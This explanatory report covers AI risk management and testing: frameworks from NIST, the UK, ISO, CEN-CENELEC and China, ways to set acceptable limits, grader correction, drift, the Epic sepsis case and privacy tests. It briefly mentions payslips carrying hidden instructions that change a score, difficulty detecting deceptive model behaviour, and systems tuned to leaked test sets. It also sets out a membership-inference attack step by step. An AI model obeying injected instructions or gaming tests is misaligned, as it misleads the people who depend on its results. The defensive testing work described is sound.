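In the United States, the best-known voluntary guidance is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, and Map covers the system's context and risks.

Under the Measure function, an organisation chooses methods and metrics, evaluates the system, tracks risks over time and checks how well its measurements work. NIST's *Measure*, a playbook of suggested actions, advises organisations to start with the most significant risks, set acceptable limits and define what to do if the system exceeds them. It also suggests documenting any risks they do not measure, with the reasons, and any metrics they considered and rejected. Recording rejected metrics makes it harder to run several tests and report only the most favourable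 result.

The playbook also recommends looking beyond averages for kinds of cases where the system fails with serious consequences. The letting company's system might answer 98% of all messages correctly but only 70% of those about gas. Since few messages concern gas, the average would hardly show the problem. NIST advises using assessors who did not build the system, and giving separate testing teams enough independence to get the system changed.

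Under the Manage function, the organisation ranks the risks it has measured and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also addresses risks from suppliers, plans how to respond to incidents and recover from them, and keeps a way to switch off a system whose results no longer fit its intended use. Measure and Manage together resemble the cycle of testing and acting on results, but NIST does not set the limits or deadlines.

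NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An organisation that cites the framework in a contract should name the version. Laws against discrimination would still apply after those references were removed, so companies should keep testing for bias.

### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

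NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring, NIST AI 800-4, is a survey of practice rather than a set of instructions. Rao and colleagues based it on three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. They started with 23 papers and added others from citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team sorted extracts from the papers the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table are invented.

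| Category | Question | What the letting company might monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong answers about deposits |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Minutes when tenants get no reply |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Tenants who think a person wrote the reply |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Payslips with hidden instructions |
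| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Rent recommendations based on rivals' confidential data |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Homelessness among rejected applicants |

Privacy and bias have no category of their own, so a company that copied this list might overlook them.

The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring are "nascent". Practitioners have trouble detecting drift, collecting logs from systems spread over many servers, and identifying deceptive behaviour by models. They share little information about incidents, and they disagree about how much checking they can automate. The evidence is expert opinion and published papers, so it shows what people find difficult but not how often monitoring fails or which method works best.

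This matters to buyers because a growing number of firms sell monitoring tools. Before relying on one, the letting company could insert 50 known errors into a copy of last month's replies and count how many the tool finds.

### The UK government's testing framework

The UK's cross-government framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is free to read and closer to day-to-day work. Mibin Boban, who chairs the government's testing community, wrote it in June 2025, and specialists from several departments and public bodies reviewed it. It is meant as a minimum baseline that public bodies can adapt to the AI systems they build or buy.

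The framework has nine test modules: data and inputs, functionality, bias and fairness, explainability, robustness against attack, speed and efficiency, integration with other systems, user acceptance and ethical review, and monitoring in use. Several modules have separate advice for rule-based, machine-learning, generative and agentic systems. A team can test every rule in a simple rule-based system but needs people to judge the answers of a generative one.

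The UK framework gives more attention than ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 to what happens just before and after release. Before release, teams check that staff can override the system, undo its decisions and shut it down, and they measure how long a shutdown takes. After release, they must retest whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes. If a difference between groups remains after testing, someone must sign it off and give reasons.

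The framework also contains sample results, such as a fairness test that a system passes with no disparity above 3%. These results only illustrate what a report might look like, so they don't justify adopting 3% as a limit. The framework has no module for competition law, so the letting company would have to add its own tests of rent recommendations.

### What a certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that auditors found the organisation's management system met the standard's requirements when they visited. It is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for testing, keeps records and follows up failures. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, so a buyer should check that the certifier meets them.

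The certificate does not show that the AI system performs well. Suppose the letting company set a limit of 20% wrong answers about deposits, tested every month, always found about 15%, and reported this to its directors. A careful auditor might question the limit, but the standard contains no figure that would rule it out. The company could keep its certificate while giving wrong answers to roughly one in seven tenants who asked about deposits.

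A certificate may also cover only part of an organisation. If the software firm's certificate covers only the team that builds its customer-support chatbot, it provides no evidence about the scoring system. A buyer should read the certificate's scope and ask for the latest test results for the version on sale, including the limits, the sample sizes and the failures.

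## Setting acceptable limits before testing

An auditor who doubts a 20% limit for wrong answers needs another figure to compare it with, and most rules don't supply one. The AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable but does not fully determine the principles for judging what is acceptable, as *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or case law clarifying what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

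Organisations therefore have to choose most limits themselves. They should do so before the test, because afterwards it is too easy to pick a limit the system has already met.

### What the draft European standard requires

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of European standard prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". CEN and CENELEC released the draft for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard on 30 March 2027, according to its catalogue page, so the details may still change.

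Under the draft, the provider's management is responsible for a policy on how to set the criteria. The provider then sets criteria for each residual risk and separate criteria for the overall residual risk, which is all of them combined. It also writes a test plan with the tests' objectives, methods and schedule. One annex covers the evidence for the criteria, which can come from observation, measurement or tests. Another covers criteria for fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination.

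In the invented letting example, the software firm might justify its 8% limit on low scores for reliable applicants with evidence that letting staff used to give low scores to 10% of them. Once the system has met the limit for each risk, the firm considers the remaining errors, leaks and successful attacks together, because one applicant could suffer all three.

The draft treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the acceptable error rate depends on the kind of answer. The letting company might accept 5% wrong answers across all messages but only 2% about deposits, where a mistake can cost a tenant money. The limit for answers about gas leaks would have to be far lower.

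### Four ways to choose a number

The easiest limit to defend is one that a regulator has already set. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from two older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

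A company can't relax an official limit to suit its results, and outsiders can use the limit to compare companies. But few official limits exist for AI, and a company may borrow one that measures the wrong thing. For example, the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, compares how often employers select people from different groups, but it doesn't measure whether they selected the right people. Companies may also stop improving once they meet the official limit, so a duty to keep reducing risk, like the nuclear industry's, is useful.

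Another option is to compare the system with the people or system it replaces. If the letting company's staff used to get 6% of answers wrong, a system that gets 5% wrong is an improvement for tenants, but the company must decide whether to compare it with average staff or the best. The right comparison also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of software that detects skin cancer. If it replaces check-ups by dermatologists, it should perform better than they do, but a lower standard may be enough if it only supplements visits to a family doctor.

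The baseline in this method can move, so risk can rise gradually without anyone noticing. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers of the most advanced models compare a new model with people, with their own previous model or with competitors' models. If the letting company allowed each update to be half a percentage point worse than the last version, six updates could each pass and together add three percentage points to the error rate. The company should keep the original staff figure as a fixed baseline.

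A company can also calculate a limit from the probability and severity of harm. Suppose the letting company receives 1,200 messages a year about gas. It estimates that 1 in 50 dangerous replies would lead to an injury, and decides to tolerate no more than one injury in 100 years. In that time it would receive 120,000 such messages and could send at most 50 dangerous replies, so the limit is one dangerous reply per 2,400 messages. To test this, it could send the system 7,200 messages about gas and require no dangerous replies. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,400 would pass only about 5% of the time.

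This method ties the limit directly to the harm, but it can make a guess look precise. If 1 in 10 dangerous replies led to an injury, the limit would be 1 in 12,000 and the test would need 36,000 messages. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a probability and a severity. If a calculated limit is too strict to test, the company should consider changing the design, for example by sending every message that mentions gas to a person.

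Finally, a company can base the limit on the state of the art. This stops it from using an outdated system when much safer ones are on sale. The draft standard defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include the latest research. The letting company could therefore compare products on the market and ignore laboratory results.

This approach is weak because the best available system may still be too dangerous. If the best message service on the market gave dangerous advice about gas in 1 reply out of 200, the letting company should not use it for gas messages. Published rankings can also mislead because they usually compare models on general tasks and do not measure how a model performs in a particular service.

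Where several of these methods apply, the company should calculate a limit using each one and normally adopt the strictest. If no system can meet that limit, people should keep doing the task.

### China's fixed pass rates

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services offered to the public, including numerical ones. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. It is a recommended standard, but it supports the official registration of services that can influence public opinion.

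| Subject | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of 31 listed risks | At least 90% | Requirement |
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in a source of training data | No more than 5% | Requirement |
| Bank of questions for testing outputs | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Reference method |
| Sample from that bank | At least 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | Reference method |
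| Questions the system should refuse | Bank of at least 500, sample of at least 300, at least 95% refused | Reference method |
| Questions the system should answer | Bank of at least 500, sample of at least 300, no more than 5% refused | Reference method |

The two refusal rates work well together because a system that refused every question would pass the first test but fail the second. Under the reference method, a service that misses any expected result for its outputs is non-compliant in that part of the assessment.

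The 90% pass rate is cruder, because it pools very different risks. The 31 risks include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination and breaches of privacy. The question bank needs only 50 questions on age discrimination, or 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. A system could give a discriminatory answer to all 50 and still pass if it did well on the rest.

The standard also does not allow for chance. A service that produces 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 passes, even though the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 88% to 92%. A service whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass about half the time. Official numbers make results easier to compare, but testers still need to choose suitable measures and allow for uncertainty.

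### Who should set the limits

One reason for regulators to set limits is that providers have a conflict of interest. A provider usually earns nothing from a system until its release, so it has a reason to choose a limit the system can meet. Rejected applicants and other people who bear the risk rarely have a say in the limit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research organisation, has examined whether the AI Act's reliance on technical standards leaves a gap in protecting fundamental rights.

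Shared limits also make companies' decisions easier to understand. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers of advanced models use their own thresholds to stop a release, while others use them to trigger stronger safeguards. In US aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone.

The main argument for letting providers set limits is that they know how people will use the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the AI Act's high-risk uses are too varied for uniform thresholds to work. They add that there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates and that European standards bodies usually avoid such value judgements. Official limits can also fall behind the technology.

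These are good arguments against a single figure for all high-risk systems, but much weaker ones against a figure for one serious harm in one kind of product, which is what aviation has. A regulator could set a maximum rate of dangerous advice about gas in message services for tenants and leave companies to set their own limits for answers about deposits. Where there is no official figure, providers should publish their limits and the evidence for them, so that customers can compare them before buying.

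### Uncertainty and the burden of proof

When a result is close to the limit, staff may need to mark more answers to establish whether the system breaches it. In the letting example, no more than 5% of answers may be wrong. Staff mark 400 answers and find 28 wrong, or 7.0%. The 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval designed for proportions, runs from about 4.9% to 9.9%. Because it includes 5%, the test has not established a breach. If staff mark 1,600 answers and find 112 wrong, the rate is still 7.0%, but the interval narrows to about 5.9% to 8.4%. The whole interval is now above the limit, so this test does establish a breach.

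For an observed rate *p* in a sample of *n*, the ends of the Wilson interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. This formula still gives a useful range when the sample contains very few or no errors, unlike the simplest textbook formula.

The company also has to decide what the test must prove. It can act only when the whole interval is above the limit, which means that the test must prove a breach. Or it can let the system pass only when the whole interval is below the limit, which means that the test must prove compliance. For a limit of 5%, many results prove neither:

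| Answers marked | Wrong answers that prove compliance | Wrong answers that prove neither | Wrong answers that prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 to 11 | 12 to 28 | 29 or more |
| 1,600 | 0 to 62 | 63 to 97 | 98 or more |

If the test must prove a breach, a system that exceeds the limit by getting 7% of answers wrong will pass more than half of all tests of 400 answers and about 8% of tests of 1,600. If the test must prove compliance, a system that gets 4% wrong, which is within the limit, will fail almost nine in ten tests of 400 answers and a little more than half of tests of 1,600.

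Whether the test must prove a breach or prove compliance also affects how much testing a provider wants to do. A small sample helps the provider if the test must prove a breach, because a breach is then harder to establish, while a provider with a good system benefits from a larger sample if the test must prove compliance. It therefore makes sense to require proof of compliance before release and wherever an error could cause serious harm. Proof of a breach is a reasonable condition for withdrawing a system already in use if its errors are minor and easy to correct. Even then, a company that finds 28 wrong answers out of 400 should mark more answers, since its best estimate of the error rate, 7%, is still above the limit.

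A confidence interval covers only sampling uncertainty, not marking mistakes by staff or differences between the test messages and what tenants really ask. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for such problems, including tests that miss some of a model's capabilities and users who get round safeguards. The letting company could aim for 4% in its tests to be more confident of staying below 5% in use.

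### One limit for each area

The company and the limits below are invented. A real company would need several limits for each area, and should also record who may accept a result outside them.

| Area | Measure | Acceptable limit | Basis | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong answers to tenants | At most 5% | Staff got 6% wrong | Compliance before release, breach in monthly tests |
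| Privacy | Replies that reveal another tenant's data | None | Severity of harm | One confirmed case is a breach |
| Security | Payslips with hidden instructions that change a score | At most 1% | Best product on the market | Compliance: at most 3 in 1,000 |
| Bias | Each ethnic group's approval rate divided by the highest group's | At least 0.80 | Four-fifths rule | Breach, but investigate any result below 0.80 |
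| Safety | Dangerous replies about gas | At most 1 in 2,400 | Probability and severity of injury | Compliance: none in 7,200 |
| Competition law | Rent recommendations that use rivals' confidential current rents | None | US settlement with RealPage, a maker of rent-pricing software | Compliance: check every data source |

Testing a sample can prove a breach, since one leak is enough, but it can't rule out other leaks. For rent recommendations, the company can check every data source the system uses, which is better than sampling.

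The company should not combine these results into one score. Suppose it gave each area a mark out of 100 and required an average of 85. If five areas scored 99 and safety scored 40, the average would be 89, and the system would pass while giving tenants dangerous advice about gas.

Some industries allow a reduction in one risk to offset an increase in another. This is hard to justify when different people bear the risks. For example, more accurate rent recommendations do not help a tenant injured by gas. The AI Act requires providers to judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk. A sensible approach is to require the system to meet every separate limit first, then judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable together.

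## Testing accuracy

In the invented letting example, no more than 5% of answers to tenants are allowed to be wrong, so somebody has to decide which ones are. An accuracy test compares each output with a *reference answer*, which the testers treat as correct. If the reference answers are unreliable, the measured error rate will be too, however large the sample.

### Where reference answers come from

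The letting company can write reference answers in advance. Its fixed test set contains 500 old messages with answers that staff have agreed on, and testers can rerun it after every update.

Staff can also draw a random sample of real replies each month and mark them. This takes longer, but it includes questions nobody thought of when writing the test set. Two people should mark some replies independently, because even careful markers disagree. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 judgements. With a 5% limit, that much disagreement could decide whether a system passes, so staff need written rules for doubtful cases before they start.

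Testers check applicant scores against what the tenants later do, so they have to wait for results, as banks do with loans. According to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, and a bank can compare predictions with defaults only after that period. A result obtained today therefore measures the system as it was a year ago. The company should store each score with the model version that produced it. If the supplier has since replaced the model, testers can run the new one on the old applications, using only information that was available when the tenants applied.

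### Outcomes exist only for approved applicants

The letting company never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have paid their rent. If it tests the scoring only on its tenants, it leaves out the people the system may have wrongly rejected. The software firm's test on 1,000 old applications from tenants who paid on time has the same weakness, because it also includes only approved applicants.

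*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem with data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of all 1,967 borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 whom Monedo had accepted in the usual way. In a separate simulation, a test on accepted applicants suggested that about 1% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the true figure was about 21%.

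The most direct remedy is to approve a few low-scoring applicants at random. Suppose 400 of the letting company's 2,000 monthly applicants get a low score, and it accepts 40 of them at random. If 10 of the 40 pay on time, about 100 of the 400 were probably reliable. If 1,500 of the 1,600 higher-scoring applicants also pay on time, there were about 1,600 reliable applicants in total, and the system gave about 100 of them, or 6%, a low score. With only one month's sample, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 10%, so the company would need to combine several months to check its 8% limit. Landlords would have to agree to the extra risk.

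Kozodoi and colleagues propose a cheaper method for companies that can't do this. It uses existing scores to estimate each rejected applicant's chance of default, simulates many possible outcomes, and averages the results over accepted and rejected applicants. They judged it partly by the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random borrower who defaults than to a random one who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. On Monedo's data, AUC estimates that ignored rejected applicants were off by about 0.12, and the new method's were off by about 0.01. But the method depends on guesses about whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and the company must keep their data to use it.

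### Calibration and consistency

A model with a high AUC can still give misleading probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If the letting system gives 500 tenants a 20% chance of arrears, about 100 of them should fall into arrears. If 150 do, the system may still rank tenants in the right order, but its estimates for this group are too low. This matters if staff use the probability itself, for example by asking for a guarantor whenever the risk is above 25%.

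A well-calibrated system may still not be useful. If 8% of all tenants fall into arrears, a system that gives every applicant an 8% chance of arrears is well calibrated overall but can't help staff choose between them.

To test calibration, testers group tenants by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who fell into arrears. A single comparison for all tenants could hide estimates that are too high for some groups and too low for others. The groups also need to be large. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 customers with an average default risk of 5%, of whom about five should default. Even if the prediction is right, chance alone will produce between one and nine defaults about 97% of the time.

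*Consistency* is whether a system gives the same answer each time it gets the same input. A message service that always gives the same wrong deadline for returning a deposit is consistent but inaccurate. Suppose testers send 100 questions ten times each and 90% of the answers are right. The system may always get the same 90 questions right and the other ten wrong, in which case staff can look for what the ten have in common. Or it may get every question right nine times out of ten, so any tenant could get a wrong answer.

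Repeating the same questions is no substitute for asking different ones. If a system answers 100 questions ten times each, and always fails the same ten and passes the rest, the 1,000 answers contain no more information about its accuracy than 100 would. The 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 94%. Treating the answers as if they came from 1,000 separate questions would wrongly narrow it to between 88% and 92%.

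### Fixed test sets and fresh samples

A fixed set of questions is best for comparing two versions of a system, because neither version can score higher by getting easier questions. A fresh sample of real messages is better for estimating how many tenants currently get wrong answers.

Fixed test sets become outdated when tenants' questions or the correct answers change. If the law on deposits changes, for example, a system that gives the new rule will fail the test.

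Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, for example if the company publishes them or sends them to a supplier that trains on customers' messages. The model may then reproduce the expected answers but be unable to answer similar questions. Staff can cause much the same problem without a leak by adjusting the system's instructions until it passes the same 500 questions. To check for either problem, testers can write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether the system does much worse on them. They should also keep part of the test set away from suppliers and from the staff who adjust the system.

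Using both kinds of test helps to locate a problem:

| Errors on the fixed set | Errors in fresh samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | The system has got worse |
| No change | Rise | Tenants' questions or the correct answers have changed |
| Fall | No change | The test has leaked, or staff have tuned the system to it |

### Using a language model as a grader

Staff can't grade all 50,000 replies a month, so the company might use a second language model to do it. Such models also make mistakes, so the share of replies they mark as wrong usually differs from the true error rate.

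Suppose the grader marks 10% of replies as wrong. Staff have checked its work and found that it catches 80% of real errors and clears 97% of correct answers. It therefore misses a fifth of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

True error rate = (share marked wrong + share of correct answers cleared − 1) ÷ (share of errors caught + share of correct answers cleared − 1)

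The corrected rate here is (0.10 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or about 9.1%. The correction can change whether a system passes a test. If the grader had marked 6% of replies as wrong, the system would seem to exceed its 5% limit, but the corrected rate would be 3.9%.

The corrected rate is uncertain partly because staff have checked only some of the grader's work. Suppose the grader marked 5,000 replies and staff estimated its reliability from 200 wrong and 200 correct answers. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% interval for the true error rate of about 5.3% to 11.8%. If staff had instead marked 400 random replies and found 36 wrong, the interval would be slightly narrower, at 6.6% to 12.2%.

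Lee and colleagues found a similar result with seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None of the graders gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human judgements used directly. A grader did better on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A company should make this comparison before assuming that a grader will save work.

Using a grader saves more work if staff can check it once and apply the same correction every month, but this is risky when the system changes. Suppose an update raises the true error rate from 9.1% to 12%, and the new errors are so plausible that the grader catches only 60% of all errors. The grader will mark 9.8% of replies as wrong, and the old correction will adjust that figure to 8.9%, so the error rate will appear to have fallen.

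Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but one grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With a single correction for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate, and the whole confidence interval was on the wrong side of zero. Staff should check the grader against human marking after every update to the system or the grader. Fiedler also advises reporting the share of errors the grader catches plus the share of correct answers it clears, minus 1. This is 0.77 in the letting example, and the closer it is to zero, the less anyone should rely on the corrected rate.

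*Reliability without Validity* (2026), the largest study of grader reliability so far, covers 541,000 judgements by 21 models from nine providers, using three benchmarks and three ways of asking for a judgement. For every model, simple agreement with the reference answers was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. The correction matters when most replies are correct. If 91% are, a grader that passes everything will agree with staff 91% of the time without finding a single error. Some models' rankings also changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so a grader's good result on other material is weak evidence that it can mark answers about tenancies.

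The same study found that graders which gave the same verdict each time often had a strong position bias, such as favoring whichever answer came first. Repeating the grading doesn't remove this bias. Using a different grader can also change the result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), graders agreed with themselves 86% of the time on repeated runs and with each other 76% of the time.

Graders can do as well as people on some tasks. In *SLR-Eval*, graders judged one specific criterion at a time, and a single grader agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as the two human reviewers agreed with each other. The letting company could do the same by asking the grader whether a reply gives the correct deadline for returning a deposit, rather than whether the reply is good.

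### Detecting drift before outcomes arrive

While the company waits a year to learn who fell into arrears, it can check whether its applicants have changed. Banks commonly use the *population stability index* for this. For each group, testers subtract its old share of all applicants from its new share and multiply the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. They then add the results for all groups.

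Suppose self-employed people rise from 10% to 20% of applicants, and everyone else falls from 90% to 80%. The index is:

(0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The index would therefore trigger no alert, even though the share of applicants who are self-employed has doubled. If the system is much less accurate for them, the overall error rate could rise noticeably.

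Du Pisanie and colleagues describe an alternative measure, the largest relative change in any group. Here it is 100%, which would trigger an alert at any sensible threshold. But it would also be 100% if a tiny group grew from 0.1% to 0.2%. The company could use both measures and set a minimum group size for the second.

The usual limits for the index also stay the same regardless of sample size or the number of groups. In one simulation in *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), the average index was above 0.25, but 27.5% of the samples had an index below 0.25. Ordinary significance tests, by contrast, are too sensitive with large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that, with 100,000 customers, a change from 50% to 50.5% men counts as strong evidence of instability under such a test.

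None of these measures shows whether the system has become less accurate. For example, the mix of applicants could stay the same while rising rents push more of them into arrears. An alert is a reason to mark more outputs or check early signs such as a missed first payment. The yearly comparison with outcomes is still needed even if there are no alerts.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan later tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and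 only 12% of those patients had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases.

Much of the difference came from the reference answers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and left out scores from after clinicians had intervened, when an alert is of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

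Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They kept the old version running silently to compare both on the same patients. The new version did better in all four systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

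Most alerts were still false. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every high score separately instead of counting patients, sepsis followed within four hours only 2% to 4% of the time.

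Wong and colleagues also warn that alerts may have influenced the reference answers. An alert can prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis includes those orders. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. The letting company could face the reverse problem if staff phone high-risk tenants before the rent is due. Fewer of those tenants will then fall into arrears, and accurate scores will look too pessimistic, so staff should record whom they phoned.

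By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

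## Testing privacy

An answer can be correct and still breach someone's privacy. In the invented letting example, the message service might tell one tenant how much rent another owes, and staff who checked only the facts would mark the reply as correct.

Personal data can leak in three ways, and each needs its own test. A model may repeat data from its training, such as a former tenant's phone number. Someone may work out from a model's behaviour that a particular person's record was in the training data (*membership inference*). Or the system may disclose data it looks up while in use, such as another tenant's current arrears.

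The software firm that trains the letting company's models has to run most tests for the first two, because those tests require control of the training data. The letting company itself should test for disclosure in use, because this depends on how it has connected the system to its records.

### Planting markers in the training data

Testers can find out whether a model memorises its training data by planting invented records, or *canaries*, in that data and checking whether the trained model has retained them. Carlini and colleagues developed this test in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) and used it on Smart Compose, a Google system that suggests text as people type.

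Suppose the software firm adds an invented message to the old correspondence it uses for training: "The door code for Jo Marlowe's flat is 482913." The code is random, so the model can only have learned it from that message. After training, testers can ask for the code, but a model may have partly memorised it without producing it. They therefore also calculate how probable the model makes each of the million possible six-digit codes, and rank them. The canary's *exposure* is:

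exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

The true code's exposure is about 19.9, the maximum, if it ranks first, and about 10 if it ranks 1,000th. An unseen code would rank in the top 1,000 only about once in 1,000 tests, so a rank that high is good evidence of memorisation. With 100 canaries, however, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will rank that high by luck, so testers should compare the canaries with similar codes they left out of the training data.

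*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which applies the method to fine-tuned language models, cautions that exposure is not the probability of recovering a secret. Even a code that ranks first may not appear when the model writes its most likely answer, so testers should report exposure and recovery separately. They also shouldn't compare exposures for codes of different lengths, because the maximum exposure depends on length and is 13.3 for a four-digit code.

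### Inferring who was in the training data

Knowing that a person's record was in a model's training data can reveal sensitive information about them. If the software firm trained a model only on tenants with rent arrears, anyone who could show that a tenant's record was used would learn that the tenant had been in arrears.

Models tend to be more confident about records they have trained on, but some records are easy to predict anyway. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, allows for this. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced it, and it works as follows:

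1. Train many reference models on similar data, some with the person's record and some without it.
2. Measure each model's confidence in the correct answer for that record, *p*, and convert it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve, with one curve for the models that had the record and another for those that did not.
3. Calculate the same score for the model under test, and divide its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second.
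4. Name the person as a member if the ratio is above a threshold, chosen to keep false positives rare.

A version that needs less computation trains all its reference models without the record, then checks whether the tested model's score is unusually high for a model not trained on it, as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) explains. Both versions need only the model's outputs, so an outsider could use them if the service returns the model's confidence scores.

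### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose testers try an attack on 5,000 people whose records were in the training data and 5,000 whose records were not. It labels 155 people as members, 150 of them correctly, and everyone else as non-members. Its accuracy is 5,145 out of 10,000, or about 51%, which is barely better than chance, but 97% of the people it labels as members are members. A different attack might be right 60% of the time across the whole group without identifying anyone with high confidence. Its average accuracy would be higher, but the first attack is a greater danger to the 150 people it exposes.

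Carlini and colleagues argue for reporting an attack's *true-positive rate*, the share of training-set members it identifies, at a very low *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. They suggest 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and their own attack, LiRA, was ten times as powerful.

In the example, the attack identifies 3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is 30 times the 0.1% that random guessing would identify, because guessing flags members and non-members at the same rate.

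How much an attacker can trust the result also depends on how many of the candidates are members. If only 100 of the 10,000 people were members, the attack would correctly identify about three of them and wrongly label about ten non-members as members.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. The training must include some randomness, so that the same data could produce many different models. A training method *M* satisfies pure differential privacy, with a privacy-loss parameter ε, if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and for any set *S* of possible results:

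Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

If ε is 0, including or removing the record doesn't change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, it can change that probability by a factor of at most about 1.1.

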